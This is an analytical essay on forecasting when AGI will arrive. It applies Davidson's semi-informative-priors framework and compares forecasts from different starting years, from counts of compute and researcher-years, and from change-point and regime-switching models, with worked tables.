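The case for 2020 over 2012 is that the earlier systems were narrow, a new way of using computing power had appeared, and the leading companies reorganised their work around it. The same kind of argument now supports 2024. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. Models trained only to predict text were poor at long chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, gave developers a new way to use computing power. Sutskever told Patel that companies had moved from scaling text prediction to scaling reinforcement learning, and by some accounts were already using more computing power on reinforcement learning.

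Baciak and colleagues begin new epochs with GPT-3, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and o1 in 2024. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who found that progress on a combined index of benchmarks became nearly twice as fast around April 2024, some months before o1. Sutskever thinks the age of scaling is giving way to another age of research, which would support an even later start, in 2025.

Counting to the end of 2026, a forecast that starts in 1956 includes 70 years without AGI. Starting in 2000 gives 26 years, 2012 gives 14, 2017 gives nine, 2020 gives six and 2024 gives two. The later the start, the less the forecast depends on the record of failures and the more it depends on the first-trial probability. Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 a year and restarts every five years will never put the annual chance below about 1/105, even after a thousand years without AGI.

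This doesn't prove that 2020 or 2024 is wrong, and a late date could be the right one.

### A rule fixed in advance

One way to stop the regress is to specify in advance what would justify a restart. Davidson's hardware thresholds come closest to this, since they give an amount of computing power and a reason why less would not be enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that government officials agree now on observable triggers for revising their planning assumptions, such as AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. These triggers are useful for deciding when to revisit a forecast, but a rise in ability doesn't by itself make the old failures irrelevant.

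Baciak and colleagues offer a formula for detecting a change of era. They treat the use of AI as a distribution over different systems and settings, and measure its spread by its entropy, which is low when a few systems dominate and high when use is spread over many. A transition occurs when entropy rises faster than some critical rate. They leave estimating the model's quantities from data to later work, so the formula can't yet exclude any year. The formula also tracks which products people use. One of their examples is January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek upset assumptions about what a good model costs. That changed the market a great deal, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to treat the failures of 2024 as uninformative.

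A rule written now for choosing a start date can't settle the choice between 2012, 2017 and 2020, because its author already knows what happened in those years. It can only constrain forecasters the next time they want to move the start date.

### Spreading the probability over several years

The other remedy is to average the forecasts from several plausible starting years, which *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends and Davidson does with 1956 and 2000. A more careful version adjusts each forecast's weight according to how well it predicted that AGI would not arrive.

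That adjustment favours late starts. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1956 and 2012 and uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 for both. Counting from 1956, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 59%. Counting from 2012, it was 88%, because this version treats the earlier failures as certain and includes only the last 14 years in the calculation. The weight on 2012 therefore rises from 50% to 60%. A 2024 start would gain even more, since it gives a 98% chance of no AGI over the period it covers. The latest date on the list will always gain the most, even if nothing important happened that year.

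Forecasters can't add start dates freely, because the initial weights must add up to 100%. To add 2024 to a list that already contains 1956, 2000 and 2012, they must take its weight from those years, and they need a reason other than that AGI hasn't arrived.

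## How much a later starting year changes the forecast

Davidson moved the starting year from 1956 to 2000 and held the other inputs fixed. The forecasts below are for AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, with each calendar year as one trial.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
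| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Dropping 44 years of failure more than doubles the forecast under Laplace's rule but makes no visible difference when the initial probability is 1/1000. Davidson explains why with a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. A traveller who arrived expecting a 1/2 chance of rain each day would now estimate 1/12, while one who expected 1/50 would estimate 1/60. Forgetting the ten days would raise the first estimate sixfold and the second by a fifth.

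Starting later adds at most about three percentage points to the forecast when the first-trial probability is within Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. The largest change in the table is the least useful because it depends on Laplace's implausibly high first-trial probability.

Davidson gives a late start 15% of the weight in the central forecast and 80% in the high-end one. All of the 15% goes to a count that begins when an AI project first uses 10²¹ operations, the brain-based threshold described earlier. Most of the 80% goes to counts that begin in 2000. When Davidson moved the central forecast's counts of calendar years and research labour to 2000 as well, the result rose by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

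Late starts also hardly affect Davidson's final range because Davidson took seriously using half a virtual success, which makes each failure count double. This lowers the forecast, while a late start raises it, and Davidson judged that the two effects roughly cancel. A reader who accepts the late start but prefers one virtual success should therefore reach a somewhat higher forecast than Davidson's.

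### Restarting in 2012, 2017 or 2020

The figures below are new calculations that apply Davidson's formula to the deep learning dates. They give the chance that someone builds AGI from 2027 through 2036, assuming nobody has built it by the end of 2026. The calculations use one trial per calendar year and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | 1956 (70 failures) | 2012 (14 failures) | 2017 (9 failures) | 2020 (6 failures) | No failures counted |
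|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 50% | 59% | 91% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Take the forecast for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a start in 2012. N is 100 and there have been 14 failures, so the chance of ten more failures is

(100 + 14 − 1) / (100 + 14 + 10 − 1) = 113/123 = 91.9%

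which leaves an 8.1% chance of AGI. Counting from 1956 changes the fraction to 169/179 and the forecast to 5.6%.

The choice among 2012, 2017 and 2020 hardly matters, because their failure counts differ by at most eight. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/(N + n + 9), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures. For N = 300, the denominator is 323 with a 2012 start and 315 with a 2020 start. By comparison, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 removes 56 failures. So people who disagree about whether the new regime began with AlexNet, the transformer or GPT-3 usually don't need to settle the question to make a forecast, unless they use a very high first-trial probability, as in Laplace's rule.

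Laplace's rule is least reliable just after a restart. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* accepts the rule only when the record is long enough to matter far more than the starting estimate, as when predicting how long Christianity will last. A restart shortens the record, so the starting estimate matters more again. With six failures since 2020, the rule gives an even chance of AGI within seven years. Davidson mocks the same reasoning with the example of a new building that has stood for a month and, by the rule, should stand for about one month more. If the 59% in the table seems alarming, the problem is the rule's starting estimate of 1/2 rather than the later starting date.

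A restart changes the forecast more under two of Davidson's variations. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and half a virtual success, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the ten-year chance from 3.9% to 7.1%. With one virtual success and an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible, the same move raises it from 3.9% to 6.3%. In the second case, the 70 failures since 1956 raise the probability of impossibility to 30%, while the 14 since 2012 raise it only to 22%. But both variations also lower the highest forecast a restart could produce, the one with no failures, from 9.2% to 8.8% and 7.3% respectively.

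A restarted forecast also falls slowly. Someone who starts in 2012 at 1/100 will have a ten-year forecast of 7.5% at the end of 2036 if AGI still hasn't arrived. That forecast won't fall until the end of 2082 to 5.6%, which is what a count from 1956 gives now.

### The most a restart can do

Failures can only lower the forecast, so a later start can raise it only by removing failures from the count. The last column of the table shows the forecast with no failures counted, as if the new regime began on the first day of 2027. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year chance can't go above 3.2%, whatever the starting year. The limit is 9.2% at 1/100 and 17% at 1/50. Starting in 2012 already brings the forecast most of the way to these limits.

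For a forecaster at 1/300, a complete restart raises the forecast by roughly half a percentage point. At 1/50, it more than doubles the forecast, from 7.8% to 17%.

Getting a higher forecast than these requires a higher first-trial probability. The next table, also a new calculation, shows the first-trial probability needed for each starting year to reach a given chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026.

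| Ten-year chance | 1956 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | No failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/21 | 1/77 | 1/82 | 1/85 | 1/91 |
| 25% | impossible | 1/17 | 1/22 | 1/25 | 1/31 |
| 50% | impossible | impossible | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/11 |

If the count starts in 1956, the 70 years without AGI count as 70 failures. They cap the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability (the chance of success assigned to the first year). Someone who counts calendar years and wants to defend 25% therefore has to start the count later. Starting in 2012 gives 25% only with a first-trial probability of 1/17, three times the highest value that Davidson thought easy to defend. Reaching 50% with no failures counted would require believing that about half of projects like AGI succeed within ten years.

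Because the forecast depends only on the sum N + n, restarting the count has the same effect as starting with a higher probability in 1956. A forecaster who restarts in 2012 at 1/100 makes the same forecasts from now on as one who started in 1956 at 1/44.

Davidson thought a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be hard to justify for 1956. People who restart the forecast in the deep learning era can reply that opinions from 1956 have no bearing on deep learning. Still, the comparison shows how much optimism a restart can add that no one has argued for. If the first-trial probability after the restart is 1/300, the equivalent for 1956 is 1/244, which is well within Davidson's range, but the restart then makes little difference to the forecast.

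### Can the old first-trial probability stay?

The calculations so far change the starting year but keep the same first-trial probability. Davidson chose the range of 1/1000 to 1/100 assuming that the count begins in 1956, and varied the starting year only afterwards. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the date, but it doesn't show that the same probability suits a count that begins in 2012.

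Keeping the old value of 1/300 amounts to claiming that AGI looked as far off in 2012 as it had in 1956, which few people who think deep learning changed everything would claim. That value came from a 25% chance of success within a century of sustained effort, so applying it to a 2012 start gives a 25% chance by 2112.

Keeping the old value also means, oddly, that a restart raises the forecast by an amount that depends only on that value and the number of years since 1956, not on anything about deep learning. Someone who began at 1/300 would have put the annual chance of AGI at 1/356 just before a restart in 2012. The restart returns it to 1/300, an increase of 19%. The increase is 56% for someone who began at 1/100 and 6% for someone who began at 1/1000. If researchers had made the same breakthrough in 1976, the increase at 1/300 would have been 7%.

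The increase from 1/356 to 1/300 is small. This fits badly with the usual reason for restarting, which is that deep learning made AGI much more likely. A forecaster who restarts for that reason should choose a value higher than 1/300 and be able to say how much higher and why.

There is also a reason to choose a lower first-trial probability. Anyone choosing one in 2012 already knew about the decades of failure, which are evidence against AGI being easy. If the forecaster takes all 56 failures into account at that point, 1/300 becomes 1/356 and the restart has no effect. Keeping 1/300 is defensible only if the forecaster thinks the old failures carry no information, or that the promise of the new method happens to offset them.

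### Choosing a new value

Davidson's method of setting N from a reference class would work for a new regime too. With one virtual success, if a fraction f of the class succeeds within m years, then

N = 1 + m(1 − f)/f

Davidson illustrates the method with an invented figure: researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which gives N = 61. If hard computer science problems were the right reference class for deep learning, and the count of years began in 2012, this N would give a 12% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026.

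The hard part is finding the right reference class. Davidson's main class consists of ambitious technologies that whole scientific fields set out to build, whereas deep learning is one method that an existing field adopted. The relevant cases would be other methods that became the main approach to an old, unsolved problem, and the forecaster would need to know how many of them solved it and how soon. The list would have to include methods that looked just as promising and then stalled, because otherwise the first-trial probability would come out much too high.

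Some of Davidson's upper limits still apply after a restart, because they don't depend on when AI research began. Scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and Davidson expected an average of fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, or less than a 5% chance for each. A 2012 start with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives AGI an 8.1% chance over a decade. AGI may well be more likely than the other nine, but the forecaster needs a reason to think so. This constraint is mild, since Davidson puts little trust in the exact figures.

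Davidson chose a new first-trial probability for one late start, the count that begins at 10²¹ operations. He worked backward from an assumed 50% chance of AGI by the time a project uses 10⁴¹ operations, a colleague's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. This gave about a 17% chance of AGI by 2036.

For comparison, Davidson tried a more optimistic hypothesis that starts counting in 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance by 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years. The resulting forecast was only 12%, even though the first-trial probability was higher. The hypothesis implied about an even chance of AGI by 2020, so the fact that AGI had not arrived lowered the forecast sharply. The late start avoided nearly all of that reduction. Davidson calls both hypotheses speculative, but the late-start one at least has a reason for its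 starting year and a separate reason for its first-trial probability.

Another approach is to estimate separately whether the new method is adequate for AGI and how long an adequate method would take. Suppose that in 2012 a forecaster gave deep learning a 50% chance of being adequate, and gave an adequate method a 50% chance of success within 20 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/21. By the end of 2026, 14 years without AGI have lowered the probability that deep learning is adequate from 50% to 37%. If it is adequate, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 23%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an 8.4% chance of AGI in that period, not counting AGI by other methods.

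That is almost the same as the forecast from a 2012 start at 1/100, even though both judgements seem quite optimistic. To get a much higher forecast, the forecaster has to be more confident that deep learning is adequate or expect it to work faster. Evidence from current systems could support either change, but it is not part of the outside view.

Historical data would be a better basis for the first-trial probability. Davidson suggested collecting the central aims of many scientific fields and checking how often the fields achieved them. He also suggested testing the framework on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. A forecast that restarts with deep learning would need similar data on methods, measuring how long each field took to succeed or give up after adopting a method. Without that data, a first-trial probability for the deep learning regime is mostly a guess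 about deep learning.

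## Counting compute and researchers instead of years

People who restart the count often do so because so little effort went into AI in its early decades. A forecaster can allow for that without discarding any years by keeping 1956 as the starting year and counting effort instead of time. The faster effort grew during a period, the more trials that period then contains.

Davidson measures effort in two ways. A trial is either a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI or a 1% increase in the compute (the amount of calculation) used in the largest training run so far.

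### Why a trial is a percentage

Davidson rejects defining a trial as an absolute amount of effort, such as one researcher-year, partly because a long run of failures would then not lower the yearly chance of success. Suppose total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, so that each year adds about a tenth of the new total. Once the failures far outnumber N, the chance of success in the coming year settles at about 10%, and it is still 10% after a thousand years of failure. If the measure is compute and the total grows fivefold a year, the chance settles at 80%. Davidson also rejects absolute amounts because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI will take.

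He also derives the percentages from a standard economic model of research. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, then

rate of increase of A = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects later research. A positive φ means that progress makes researchers more productive, and a negative one means that ideas get harder to find. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because twentieth-century research fields kept adding researchers at an exponential rate while their rate of progress stayed roughly constant. The equation then gives

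A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is total researcher-years and k is a constant. A 1% rise in R therefore always produces the same percentage rise in A. If φ is 0.5, for example, A rises by 2.01%. Davidson's last step is to assume that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He has an impression that breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. He also thinks that giving equal chances to absolute rises in A would spread the forecast over too few orders of magnitude, given how little anyone knows about the difficulty of AGI. For compute, he puts growth in the largest training run in place of the number of researchers.

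Under this definition, a year's weight depends on how fast effort was growing, not on how large it was. If the number of researchers had grown at a steady percentage rate since 1956, 2020 would count the same as 1960, even though far more people were working in 2020.

### Counting researcher-years

Davidson estimates that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, based mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown at that rate for two decades. Estimates from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%. The number of US researchers across all fields grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson treats this rate as typical and gives AI extra trials for growing faster.

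At 11%, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% rises as a typical year. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 typical years of further trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8.0%

which is close to Davidson's 7.9% and almost double the 4.2% from calendar years. A forecaster who counted the extra trials ahead but forgot the extra failures would get 9.9%.

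A faster steady growth rate multiplies past and future trials by the same factor. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore stays below 20% however fast the field grows at a steady rate, because 16 of the 80 years between 1956 and 2036 were still to come in 2020. The forecast can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up.

### Counting compute

Training compute grew faster after 2010. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, whose estimates a later section examines, it doubled about every 20 months before then. That is about 32 doublings between 1956 and 2010, or 35 counting from 1952, the date of the earliest systems in the dataset. Between 2010 and early 2022, compute grew by a factor of 10 billion, or about 33 doublings. Measured in doublings, people tried about as much in those 12 years as in the previous 54.

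The second figure is higher than the study's headline trend would give, since doubling every six months produces only 24 doublings in 12 years. Most of the difference probably comes from the very large systems that companies began to train around 2015, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as systems on the main trend. Davidson's definition is based on the largest run, so the higher figure suits it better.

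Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute would have doubled about 11 times between early 2022 and the end of 2026, bringing the total to roughly 76 doublings since 1956. Ten more years at the same rate would add another 23.

To compare these figures with the calendar forecasts, suppose each 0.6 doublings, a year of growth at the old pace, counts as one trial. The period up to 2010 then contains 54 failures, as before, but the years since contain about 74 instead of 16. The table shows the recalculated chance of AGI from 2027 through 2036, using one virtual success.

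| How trials are counted | Failures so far | Trials ahead | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years from 1956 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Calendar years from 2012 | 14 | 10 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Compute from 1956, growing 5x a year | 128 | 38 | 8.2% | 14% |
| Compute from 1956, growing 2.5x a year | 128 | 22 | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Compute from 1956, back to the pre-2010 pace | 128 | 10 | 2.3% | 4.2% |

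If fivefold growth continues, counting compute from 1956 raises the forecast much more than restarting the calendar in 2012, even though it nearly doubles the number of failures. It also raises the highest possible ten-year forecast from 12.5% to 23%. But if growth falls back to its old pace, the forecast is lower than one based on calendar years since 1956, because the extra failures still count and the extra future trials never take place.

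Converting doublings to trials requires judgement. Davidson based his conversion on an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed had therefore halved about 5.5 times while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he mostly treated one doubling of researcher-years as worth five doublings of compute. This makes each doubling of compute count about twice as much as in the table, and would raise the 8.2% to about 12%.

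### Davidson's results

Davidson's 2021 forecasts of AGI by 2036 rise with each change of unit:

| One trial | Central | High first-trial probability | High first-trial probability, 2000 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A late start already gets half the weight in the first two figures of the compute row, so the row isn't a pure alternative to a restart. Using only a 1956 start and the conversion described above, Davidson got about 10% instead of 15%.

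A late start also raises the forecast more when trials are defined by research effort instead of calendar time. With a high first-trial probability, starting in 2000 adds three percentage points to the calendar-year forecast and ten to the researcher-year forecast, because the late start excludes more failed trials when each trial is a researcher-year.

The compute forecasts also depended on a guess about future spending. Davidson guessed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in the conservative case and $100 billion in the aggressive one. With the fall in prices he expected, those budgets would buy about 6 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁹ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. So nearly all the trials that the conservative forecast expected by 2036 had taken place by 2025, without producing AGI. If the largest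 run grew fivefold a year, it would pass the aggressive figure around 2030. Davidson's 15% is therefore out of date. More trials have since failed, which lowers the estimate, but many more are probably still to come before 2036, which raises it.

### A late start set by compute

Davidson calls the count described earlier the evolutionary anchor. It starts at the brain-based threshold of 10²¹ operations and gives AGI a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ operations, the estimate for animal evolution.

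The arithmetic is easy in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). There are 20 of them between the start and the point of even odds. GPT-3 had gone about 2.5 past the start, and Davidson's conservative guess about spending added 3.3 more by 2036. The chance of AGI during those 3.3 is

3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13%

and the aggressive guess, which adds 6.3, gives 22%. Grok 4 went 5.7 orders of magnitude past the start. Ten years of fivefold growth from there would add seven more, for a 21% chance of AGI.

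The estimate of the brain's computing power is a weak basis for the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that such estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters assume rather than show that AGI becomes possible at the brain's level. Still, the forecast doesn't depend much on where the count starts. Raising the threshold a thousandfold, to 10²⁴, increases the forecast only from 21% to 26%. Slowing the growth of compute to its pre-2010 pace lowers it from 21% to about 7%.

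### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in a 2023 interview with Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. It has three steps:

1. AGI almost certainly needs more compute than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, and less than a brute-force repeat of evolution.
2. Someone who knows nothing more should spread their probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between.
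3. Developers are now crossing those orders of magnitude about four times as fast as they did for most of AI's history, so the chance of AGI per year is unusually high.

Shulman expected current growth to cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years. Assuming AGI is possible at all, he therefore put much of his probability on its arriving in that time. Davidson's figures give a similar result. Grok 4's training compute is about 14 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹ operations, and ten years of fivefold annual growth would cover seven of them.

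Spreading the probability evenly across orders of magnitude of compute, up to an upper limit, gives a much higher forecast than the evolutionary anchor. In Davidson's usual formula, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. With an even spread and an upper limit, each order of magnitude that developers cross without reaching AGI leaves fewer remaining, so the chance of reaching AGI in the next one rises. When Davidson spread 80% of the probability evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ and left 20% for anything beyond, he got a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with conservative spending and 29% with aggressive spending. He recommends this approach to people who are confident that AGI will arrive before compute reaches the upper limit. Anyone who doubts that evolution's compute would be enough has less reason to accept it.

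If rapid growth makes the yearly chance of AGI high, that chance must fall when growth slows. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the table above gives a chance of about 0.9% in 2027 under fivefold growth. A return to the pre-2010 pace would cut that to 0.23%.

There are several reasons to expect compute growth to slow somewhat. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) extrapolates from OpenAI's own spending projections and finds that the company's compute will follow its past trend until about 2028, then grow more slowly. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense. Leading companies have also increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that supply.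 Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the fourth row of the table.

Taken literally, the compute definition oddly implies that AGI has no chance of arriving in a year without a new compute record. Such a year contains no trials, even if researchers are improving systems of the same size. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that goes into AI research, but found it harder to measure and forecast.

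### Using an effort count with a restart

A forecaster who counts effort may still need a restart, depending on the reason for it. If the reason is that people tried much less before 2012, the effort count is enough, because it already gives those years less weight. If the reason is that old methods or small computers could not have produced AGI, the forecaster still needs a restart. Counting compute from 1956 treats a doubling in 1965 as being as likely to succeed as one in 2025, which is hard to believe if AGI needs anything like the computing power of a brain. The evolutionary anchor uses both adjustments without counting anything twice, because the threshold concerns how much compute AGI needs, while the number of trials concerns how fast compute is growing.

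Restarting the count in 2012 and counting trials by compute is double counting if the same fact justifies both. This happens if someone restarts in 2012 because training compute began to grow faster around then. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and fivefold growth, counting compute from 1956 raises the ten-year forecast from 5.6% to 14%, which already reflects the faster growth. Restarting in 2012 as well raises the forecast to about 19%, and the extra five points need a separate justification. Even after the restart, there have been about 65 failed trials at the old pace, nearly as many as the calendar count gives since 1956.

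The choice of first-trial probability can lead to the same mistake. Davidson warns that forecasters who already allowed for fast growth when setting it should put more weight on calendar years. For example, a forecaster might restart the count of trials in 2012 and pick a higher first-trial probability because so much money is going into AI. If they then count what that money buys as extra trials, they count the investment twice.

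*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and that "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A forecaster who uses the tenfold figure for the future must also include the algorithmic gains of earlier decades when counting how much effective compute has failed to produce AGI. Effective compute already includes the compute that deep learning saves, because deep learning is itself an improvement in algorithms. Restarting the count at the deep learning era therefore needs some further reason, such as evidence that deep learning can do things that the older methods could not have done with any amount of compute.

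## Assigning a probability to a change of regime

A forecast that restarts the count in 2012 assumes that a new regime began that year, while one that counts from 1956 assumes that none has begun since. Few people are certain of either assumption, which is a reason to average over both hypotheses and adjust their weights as evidence comes in.

Economists face a similar choice when they suspect that the average of a series has shifted. They can estimate the new average from the few observations made after the shift, or from the full record, which is larger but partly out of date. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) gives a formula for the forecast error that each choice adds. Suppose 20 of 100 observations come after the shift. Using only those 20 adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the squared forecast error, in units of the series' random variance. Using all 100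 adds 0.01 for sampling noise, plus (0.8 × d)², where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The two errors are equal when d is 0.25, so if the shift is smaller than that, the forecaster does better to keep the old data, even knowing exactly when the shift happened. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the same trade-off arises in more general models.

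Pesaran and Pick propose averaging the forecasts from many starting dates. For all but the smallest shifts, this gives a smaller error than using the whole record, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the shift happened. If the shift is large and its date is known, using only the recent data can do even better. But their series provide a new measurement every period, while the AGI record consists of 70 observations that are all "not yet". That record can't show how large a shift was, so the forecaster has to supply hypotheses about its size too.

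### Why the weights must change

Davidson's button example shows why the weights in an average have to change with the evidence. A single hidden coin toss has determined whether each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound (heads) or a 1% chance (tails). The first press therefore has a 40.5% chance of a pop. If it is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

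Davidson shows that keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. Alex gives equal weight to a button that pops half the time and a button that never pops. The chance of three silent presses is then 56%. But if Alex never changes the weights, each press has a 75% chance of silence, so the chance of three silent presses is 42%. Someone could offer Alex bets at both prices and profit whatever the button does.

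For AGI, Davidson tried equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, counting each calendar year from 1956 as a trial. With the weights held fixed, the forecast from 2020 was a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. Updating the weights on 64 years without AGI changed them to 7.4%, 36% and 56%, and lowered the forecast to 5.4%.

Davidson found that updating has almost no effect on rules with a late start, because they count few failures. One mixture put half the weight on calendar years from 1956 and half on researcher-years in a very fast-growing field. Updating lowered the forecast from 7.6% to 6.8% when the researcher-year count began in 1956, but only from 9.9% to 9.7% when it began in 2000.

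This doesn't hold for every mixture. If the three calendar-year rules all start in 2000, updating still lowers the forecast from 16% to 11%, because 20 failures are surprising for someone who began at 1/10. Without the 1/10 rule, the forecast falls only from 6.7% to 6.3%.

### Change-point models

A change-point model treats the date of a change as unknown. *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) develops a version in which each observation has a hidden, numbered label for the regime it came from. From one period to the next, the label either stays the same or increases by one.

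Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use such a model to make a running forecast. They keep a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. Each new observation leads to four steps:

1. For each run length, work out how probable the observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. Let each run either grow by one period or drop to zero because a change has occurred. The chance of a change is the hazard.
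3. Rescale the probabilities of the run lengths so that they add up to 100%.
4. Forecast the next observation under each run length, and average the forecasts using those probabilities.

In an AGI forecast, each year's observation is whether AGI arrived. The unknowns are the years in which regimes began and the chance of success in each regime. The forecaster updates the probability of each starting year and the estimated chance of success since then, and uses both to predict the chance of AGI next year. Adams and MacKay assume that the rates before and after a change are independent, so the estimate restarts completely at every change. The next section considers regimes that share information.

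One example of detecting a change of regime uses the dates of coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. A change in the danger of mining shows up in those data as longer or shorter gaps between explosions. AGI has never arrived, so there are no gaps to compare. Even if the annual chance of AGI rose from 1/350 to 1/50 in 2012, AGI would most likely still not have arrived. The probability of a new regime therefore has to come mainly from the forecaster's prior and from evidence other than the absence of AGI so far.

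### Regime-switching models

In a regime-switching model, old regimes can return. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modeled changes in an economy's growth as moves between a few unobserved states. Applying the model to US output after the Second World War, Hamilton found that growth repeatedly shifted from positive to negative, and that the states matched expansions and recessions.

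The unknowns are the current state, the behaviour of the series in each state, and the chance of moving from each state to every other. Song and Woźniak (2020) explain in *Markov Switching* how to combine them. The forecaster estimates the probability of each state from the data so far, uses the transition probabilities to calculate how likely each state is in the next period, and weights each state's forecast by that probability.

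Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI research is either advancing quickly or stalled. A forecaster gives 80% to the fast state, with a 10% chance each year of leaving it and a 5% chance each year of leaving a stall. The probability of fast progress next year is

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 73%

Without new evidence, this probability falls over the years towards 33%, the long-run share of time that research would spend in the fast state.

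A change-point model suits a lasting discovery, such as how to train deep networks, which researchers are unlikely to forget, while a switching model suits funding and enthusiasm, which can collapse and recover. Deep learning could combine a permanent improvement in methods with a temporary surge in effort.

### Two hypotheses about 2012

The simplest mixture has two hypotheses. Under A, there has been one regime since 1956. Under B, research had no chance of producing AGI before 2012, when a more promising regime began.

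| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/300 | 1/50 |
| Failures counted by the end of 2026 | 70 | 14 |
| Chance of no AGI by then | 299/369 = 81% | 49/63 = 78% |
| Chance of AGI in the next ten years | 10/379 = 2.6% | 10/73 = 13.7% |

The absence of AGI so far does little to distinguish A from B. Its probability is 0.78 under B and 0.81 under A, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. The 56 years before 2012 slightly favour B, under which AGI was certain not to arrive in that period, and the 14 years since slightly favour A.

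Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10% probability on B, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by 0.96 gives a probability of 9.6%. The ten-year forecast is then

0.096 × 13.7% + 0.904 × 2.6% = 3.7%

If the forecaster then adds evidence of rapid progress since 2012 that is 20 times as likely under B as under A, the odds on B rise to about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. The forecast rises to 10.2%.

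A few years of evidence can outweigh decades, because evidence changes the odds according to how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than the other, not how long it took to collect. Seventy years without AGI changed the odds by 4%, because both hypotheses made that outcome likely. The evidence of progress covers only 14 years but multiplies the odds by 20.

The table shows the ten-year forecast for other starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

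| Initial probability of B | No evidence of progress | 5 times likelier under B | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 13.6% |

The forecast can't exceed the 13.7% that B gives by itself, however strong the evidence is. A higher forecast requires a hypothesis with a higher first-trial probability.

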